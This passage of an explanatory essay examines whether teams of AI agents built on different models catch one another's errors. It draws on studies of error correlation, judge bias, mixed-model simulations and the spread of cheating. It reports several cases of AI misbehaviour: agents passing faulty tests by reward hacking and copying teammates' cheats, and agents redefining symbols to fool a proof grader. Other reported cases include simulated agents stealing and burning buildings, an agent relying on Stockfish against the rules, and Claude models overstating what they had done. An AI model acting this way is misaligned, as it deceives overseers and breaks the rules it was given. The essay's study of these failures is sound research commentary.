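Model generation may be the largest difference. When Shen and colleagues replaced Claude Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, the ethical disadvantage of working in a team fell from 0.48 to 0.05 in the consultancy, on a scale from 0 to 1. It fell from 0.15 to 0.01 in another software task, deciding which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, and stayed at 0.14 in the news task. The upgrade thus nearly removed the problem in two of the three settings without any change to the mix of models. They found no consistent gap for the two GPT models they tested, partly because GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. Claudius and Cash ran on models from 2025, so differences between their shop and a Village project from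 the summer of 2026 would largely reflect a year of progress in the models.

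## Do different models make different mistakes?

The usual argument for a mixed team is that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes. This works only if the two tend to make different mistakes. Error correlation is how much more likely one model is to get a case wrong when another model gets it wrong. It can't be measured in the Village because nobody there gives several agents the same questions and grades their answers. Other researchers have measured it, and a few have compared mixed groups with single-model groups on the same task.

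### What a second opinion is worth

Suppose one agent, the maker, answers a set of questions, and another, the checker, works out its own answers and objects when they differ from the maker's. Each is wrong on a share p of the questions. The correlation between their errors, r, is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. Both agents are wrong on a share p² + r·p(1−p) of the questions. The p² is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from shared weaknesses.

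If the maker and the checker are each wrong on 30% of cases (p = 0.3) and their errors have a correlation of 0.1, both are wrong on 0.09 + 0.1 × 0.21 = 0.111, or 11.1% of cases. At a correlation of 0.7, both are wrong on 23.7%. The checker therefore misses 37% of the maker's errors at the lower correlation and 79% at the higher one. These inputs are illustrative and don't describe any particular models.

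This assumes that the checker looks at every claim. If it looks at only a fraction c of the maker's claims and misses a share m of the errors among them, the share of all errors that survives is 1 − c(1 − m).

| How much the checker looks at | Errors surviving at r = 0.1 | Errors surviving at r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim | 37% | 79% |
| One claim in five | 87% | 96% |
| One claim in five, in each of ten rounds | 44% | 81% |

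When both check every claim, a very different model removes 42 percentage points more of the errors than a near-copy does. When both check one claim in five, the advantage shrinks to about 8 points. A near-copy that checks everything removes more errors than a very different model that checks a fifth of the claims, and the different model would have to check a third to match it. When models check hardly anything, as in the search for o3's contact list, using models from different developers has little chance to help.

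Time can make up for sparse checking. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (Gutiérrez, 2025) models a network in which statements drift from the truth, get repaired, or start out as fabrications. In the model, giving each false claim even a small chance of outside review moves the network to a state in which true statements dominate. The table's last row is a crude version of this. If every claim has a fresh one-in-five chance of being checked in each of ten rounds, the checker reaches nearly nine in ten claims. Most of the surviving errors are then ones it can't detect, so the correlation matters a great deal again. But the chance of a check probably doesn't stay constant in the Village, where agents copy a claim into their notes and then treat it as settled.

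The formula also leaves out two things that matter for a real team. First, it counts every case in which both agents are wrong as a miss, but they may give different wrong answers and so reveal a problem, as three agents did with a coat hanger. This counts in favour of mixing. Second, a checker that is wrong 30% of the time will object to good work, which counts against mixing. At a correlation of 0.1 it rejects 27% of the maker's correct answers, compared with 9% at 0.7. When exactly one of two equally accurate agents is wrong, it is the checker half the time. An objection is therefore a reason to look again, but the team still needs a way to find out who is right.

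### How much the mistakes overlap

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models that are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. They used 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and 349 models' answers to about 12,000 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On Helm, pairs of models agreed on 60% of the questions that both got wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

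This is a different quantity from r and can't go straight into the formula. It measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, about 40% of joint errors would have shown up as a disagreement, so a second model helps, though less than would be expected by chance.

When two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same developer, but only by about 7 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2 on Helm, after the researchers allowed for accuracy and other features. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer. The researchers estimated that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on their errors about 13 points more often than an average pair. Some of these overlaps are hard to explain. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company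 Writer agreed on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with CAPA, a measure that is closer to r. CAPA builds on an older measure called error consistency. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they actually coincide on 91%, which is halfway between 82% and perfect overlap, their error consistency is 0.5. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals r. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gave each option.

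One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, and this trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. Harder questions raised the similarity only slightly, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

These two studies aren't fully independent, since both use data from the Hugging Face leaderboard. Errors in the tests' answer keys could also explain part of the trend. When a key is wrong, two good models that give the true answer are both marked wrong, which makes accurate models look more alike than they are. Researchers have had to correct errors in MMLU, the question set behind the Helm data. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in a third dataset, where 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, but an odd human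 rating there would have the same effect as a wrong answer key.

Still, the overlap has practical consequences. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. When each firm ranked applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with about 0.3% if the firms' rankings had been unrelated.

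The models in both studies were available by early 2025, and the Village's current agents are far more capable. If the trend has continued, a Claude and a GPT of 2026 share more of their errors on exam questions than their predecessors did. It is less clear whether they also share the errors that matter in the Village, where the agents' characteristic mistakes have often differed by developer. o3 invented resources and Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed its misclicks on bugs, while the Claudes tended to exaggerate what they had achieved. Tekofsky mentions that Claude Opus 4 claimed to have completed more than 50 benchmark tests when it had done only a fraction of them.

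### Judges that favour models like themselves

A model that checks a teammate's work is often more like a judge than a second exam candidate, because it reads finished work and decides whether to accept it. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' answers to difficult questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like its own. One of Alibaba's larger Qwen models marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. But on a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen 41%.

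Across the nine judges, the correlation between a model's marks and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. Much of this is because better models deserve better marks and also resemble the judges more. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, but remained significant for all nine.

Kim and colleagues explain how a judge model can overrate models from its own company without having any preference for them. They used the judge's own answers as the answer key, so a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. Judges therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a correct answer counted as wrong whenever the judge had got the question wrong.

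This fits Anthropic's explanation of why the manager in Project Vend missed what the shopkeeper missed. It is also a reason to choose a checker from another developer, although the developer's name is only a rough guide, since text-unicorn and Writer's model made nearly identical errors. A better way to find an independent checker is to compare the two models' errors on a sample of the actual work. Source documents help too, as they did for Waites's Corroborator.

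### Several models or several tries at one

In 2024, the evidence seemed to favour mixing different models. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) describes a method in which several "proposer" models each answer a question and an "aggregator" model combines their answers into a new one. Results were consistently better when the proposers were different models.

Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, asked whether the gain came from having different models or from having several answers. They kept the aggregator and the number of answers the same, but took all six answers from the best proposer, WizardLM-2-8x22B. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of how well models follow instructions, a judge based on GPT-4 compares each response with one by GPT-4. The combined answers from six different models won 59.1% of these comparisons, and the combined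 answers from WizardLM won 65.7%.

The mixed group still beat a single answer from WizardLM, which won 53.1%. So mixing helped in a sense, but sampling WizardLM repeatedly helped more, probably because the proposers differed in quality. The weakest of the six won only 25.4% on its own. Scores from a GPT-4 judge need some caution because of how judges treat similar models, but Li and colleagues got the same result on tests with fixed answers.

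These tests used three small models with different strengths, one in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. They compared each of 13 mixtures with six answers from the specialist in the subject being tested. The specialist's answers scored higher than the best mixture in all three subjects, though by very different margins. The scores were 69.0% against 68.9% in general knowledge and 50.8% against 47.0% in code.

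Mixing models did slightly better when the questions came from all three subjects and the team had to use the same proposers for every question. The best mixture, three answers from the mathematics model and three from the code model, averaged 60.0%, compared with 59.7% for six answers from the code model. Sending each question to the right specialist would have raised the average to 62.7%. So the main benefit of having different models was their different strengths, and choosing the right model for each question used those strengths better than combining answers.

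Li and colleagues also varied the proposers and the randomness of their answers, then estimated how the final score depended on the proposers' average accuracy and the diversity of their answers. Each raised the score when the other stayed the same. A typical rise in accuracy added 2.6 to 4.7 points, depending on the subject, while a typical rise in diversity added 1.4 to 2.8.

Even when two models are equally good individually, mixing their answers can do worse than using only one of them. Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B both scored about 66% on general knowledge. Combining three answers from each scored 70.7%, which was better than six from Qwen (69.0%) but worse than six from Llama (71.3%). Someone who didn't know in advance which model's answers would combine better might reasonably have chosen the mixture as the safer option.

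The proposers in these experiments each answered once, separately, with no memories or shared chat. This makes the comparison unusually clean, but it leaves out most of what goes wrong in the Village, where agents see one another's errors before forming their own views.

### The same town with one model and with four

The closest thing to a Village with a control group is the simulated town in *EMERGENCE WORLD*. Emergence AI, a company that develops AI agents, ran the same simulation with five populations. Four of the populations each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models.

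Each town ran for 15 days with ten agents and the same roles, rules and tools. Agents had to earn energy to stay alive. They could propose and vote on laws. They could also steal, attack one another and burn down buildings, although this was against the rules. The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Groks, two Claudes and two GPTs. The rates below are crimes as a share of all actions.

| Model | Survivors out of ten in its own town | Crime rate in its own town | Crime rate in the mixed town |
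|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0% | 0.04% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.4% | 0.5% |

Three of the ten agents in the mixed town survived. If each agent had fared as its model did in a single-model town, five would have survived, the three Geminis and the two Claudes. The mixed town's survival rate was therefore somewhat worse than the weighted average for its models, and far worse than that of the all-Claude or all-Gemini town.

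The most striking change was in Grok's behaviour. Its crime rate was about a tenth of what it had been among other Groks, which the researchers attribute to the calmer agents around it. That is plausible, but the all-Grok town destroyed itself within four days, so its rate covers only a short, violent period, with no calmer period afterwards to lower the average. The changes in the Claude and GPT rates are too small to mean much, since the two Claudes, for example, committed only three crimes in more than 8,000 actions.

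The mixed town also gives a reason not to treat a model's record as fixed. Two of its three Gemini agents committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, and the third committed three. All three ran on the same model in the same town, so their roles or early experiences must account for much of the difference.

Agents disagreed more in the mixed town, where around half of votes were in favour of proposals, compared with 98% in the Claude town. This is some evidence that different models are less inclined to approve one another's ideas uncritically, although the Village's agents agreed to nearly everything o3 asked despite coming from different developers. Agents may be more willing to dissent in a vote than in reply to a chat request.

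Emergence AI ran each population several times and says the general pattern held, but the figures come from one representative run of each. Most of the models were also their developers' cheaper ones. In September 2026 the company released a sequel, Emergence World 2, with seven identical worlds and staged crises such as phishing attacks. Barkley (2026) reports in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* that agents accepted false information from one another without verifying it. Barkley doesn't say whether those agents shared a model, so the incident doesn't show what effect mixing models has.

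### The Village with one agent

When the Village staff reran goals with a single agent, that agent typically did about as well as the whole group. Tekofsky doesn't name the models or the goals, or say how the staff judged effectiveness.

Even so, this counts somewhat against the idea that a mixed team achieves more than its members would separately. In late 2025 the Village had up to ten agents, so a single agent that matched them used roughly a tenth of the agent-hours. Either the others contributed little, or they took up enough of the team's time to cancel out what they contributed. Tekofsky leans towards the second explanation and suggests that the best agents may be more capable when they work alone.

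The agents' unequal speed is part of the explanation. During an AI chess tournament, Claude Opus 4.5 played 15 matches while Claude 3.7 Sonnet played eight. When the agents built a digital museum, Opus made 18 exhibits and Sonnet made eight. An agent like Opus can replace two or three slower ones. But it could hardly match ten agents at making exhibits, because every agent's exhibits add to the total. The solo results therefore probably come from goals that need one good product, such as a fundraising page.

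The reruns removed the other agents and the other models at the same time, so they cast doubt on the value of the team but do not show whether mixing different models was the problem.

### How cheating spreads among copies

Errors can also spread because one agent's bad example changes what the others are willing to do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. In the first 14 experiments, every agent ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The last three repeated the main conditions with other models, one model at a time. None of the experiments had models from different developers work together in a live team.

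The agents had to solve programming problems that each had one faulty test, which every correct program failed. They could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer the faulty test required. Their instructions prohibited cheating. In most of the team experiments, each agent could open a record of its teammates' submissions.

Agents working alone cheated in 7% of cases. When the record showed a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted", 94% of agents cheated too, compared with 4% when it showed only honest work. In networks of 256 agents that could each see six neighbours' code, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. This happened on only one of the two problems that Vaid gave the networks, and on the other all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

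Other models differed widely. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 9% to 86% for gpt-4.1, but only from 17% to 58% for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A luna agent had apparently written the cheat that all these models read, so cheating can spread from one model to another, at least among OpenAI's models. Opus 5.5's result may not hold for other Claude models. Vaid notes that other researchers found Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

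A mixed team that included a model like Opus 5.5 would have at least one honest member. To help the rest, that member would have to report the fault early and in a place where the others pay attention. When Vaid placed an honest agent's note about the fault in the record of submissions, 78 of 84 agents cheated, hardly fewer than the 81 who cheated without it. A warning in the team chat worked much better, cutting the number from 54 to 18 when the cheat had no label. With two warnings, 2 of 80 agents cheated. But once the record had labelled the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite a warning.

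There is strong evidence that copies of the same model can catch one another's errors when that is their job. A luna agent wrote the warnings that stopped other luna agents from cheating. Vaid also appointed luna agents as reviewers, and they rejected 171 of 172 cheats. An agent's role can change what it notices or objects to, so r isn't a fixed property of a pair of models.

Catching the cheats didn't stop them from spreading, though. Even with those rejections on the record, 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat went on to cheat. Other agents could still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass the test. Vaid suggests testing whether removing rejected work from the record would help.

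Cheating mostly did not carry over through notes, which is more encouraging for agents with the Village's kind of memory. Within a single conversation, 70% of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. False beliefs in the Village, by contrast, have survived many rewrites. An agent probably has more reason to write down a supposed fact about its project than a trick it used on one test.

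The DeepMind swarm, in which copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro both cheated and objected, had a similar gap in checking. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that the cheating agents redefined mathematical symbols inside their proofs, which turned hard statements into trivial ones. The automatic grader was the only checker that could reject a proof. It searched for banned words, compared code and confirmed that the code compiled, but it did not fully check what the statements meant, so it failed to detect the false proofs.

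### When a weaker teammate is worth having

The Village's best agents have always worked with weaker ones, so it matters whether a less accurate checker can make up for its lower accuracy by making different mistakes. If a maker is wrong on a share p of cases and a checker is wrong on a share q, both are wrong on a share pq + r·√(p(1−p)q(1−q)), where r is the correlation between their errors.

Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that a strong maker is wrong on 10% of tasks and one of two models checks its work. The first checker is a near-copy that is also wrong on 10%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.7 with the maker's. The second is a weaker model that is wrong on 30%, with a correlation of 0.1. In 1,000 tasks, the maker makes 100 errors. The near-copy catches 27 of them and wrongly objects to 27 correct answers. The weaker model catches 56 but wrongly objects to 256 correct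 answers.

The weaker model is the better checker if the team can settle an objection quickly, for example by running the program or opening the web page, because it finds twice as many errors and each false alarm takes only a moment to settle. It does more harm than good if settling an objection takes an hour, or if the maker gives in whenever anyone objects. Village agents have tended to give in, as GPT-5 did in the saboteur game.

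Li and colleagues' last experiment illustrates what happens when a team blends answers instead of testing them. They combined 30 of one model's answers to general-knowledge questions, then added another model's answers. Adding a model of about the same ability raised accuracy by around 2%. Adding one that scored about five points lower reduced it by more than 1.5%. The aggregator had no way to look anything up, so it couldn't reliably keep the second model's good answers and discard the bad ones.

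A smaller model can contribute a lot to a larger one if it has knowledge the larger one lacks. Goel and colleagues trained small models on particular tasks, then trained larger models on their answers. This raised the larger models' average accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small models' 79.2%. The larger models gained more on tasks where the two had made different mistakes, even after controlling for the difference in accuracy. But the small models were specialists and started out more accurate on average at these tasks. Training also changes a model permanently, whereas a Village agent only records what it learns in its notes.

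By these standards, the Village was a poor place to mix models in 2025. Tekofsky writes that Claude agents led on nearly every goal that year, so the other developers' models were mostly weaker teammates, and few were specialists in anything the team needed. The only two clear exceptions she names are o3, which won a debate competition, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which won the chess tournament by using Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human. The tournament's only checkmates came from agents that let Stockfish choose their moves. The staff list this as one of the incidents that called for more oversight, since the agents were supposed to be playing chess themselves.
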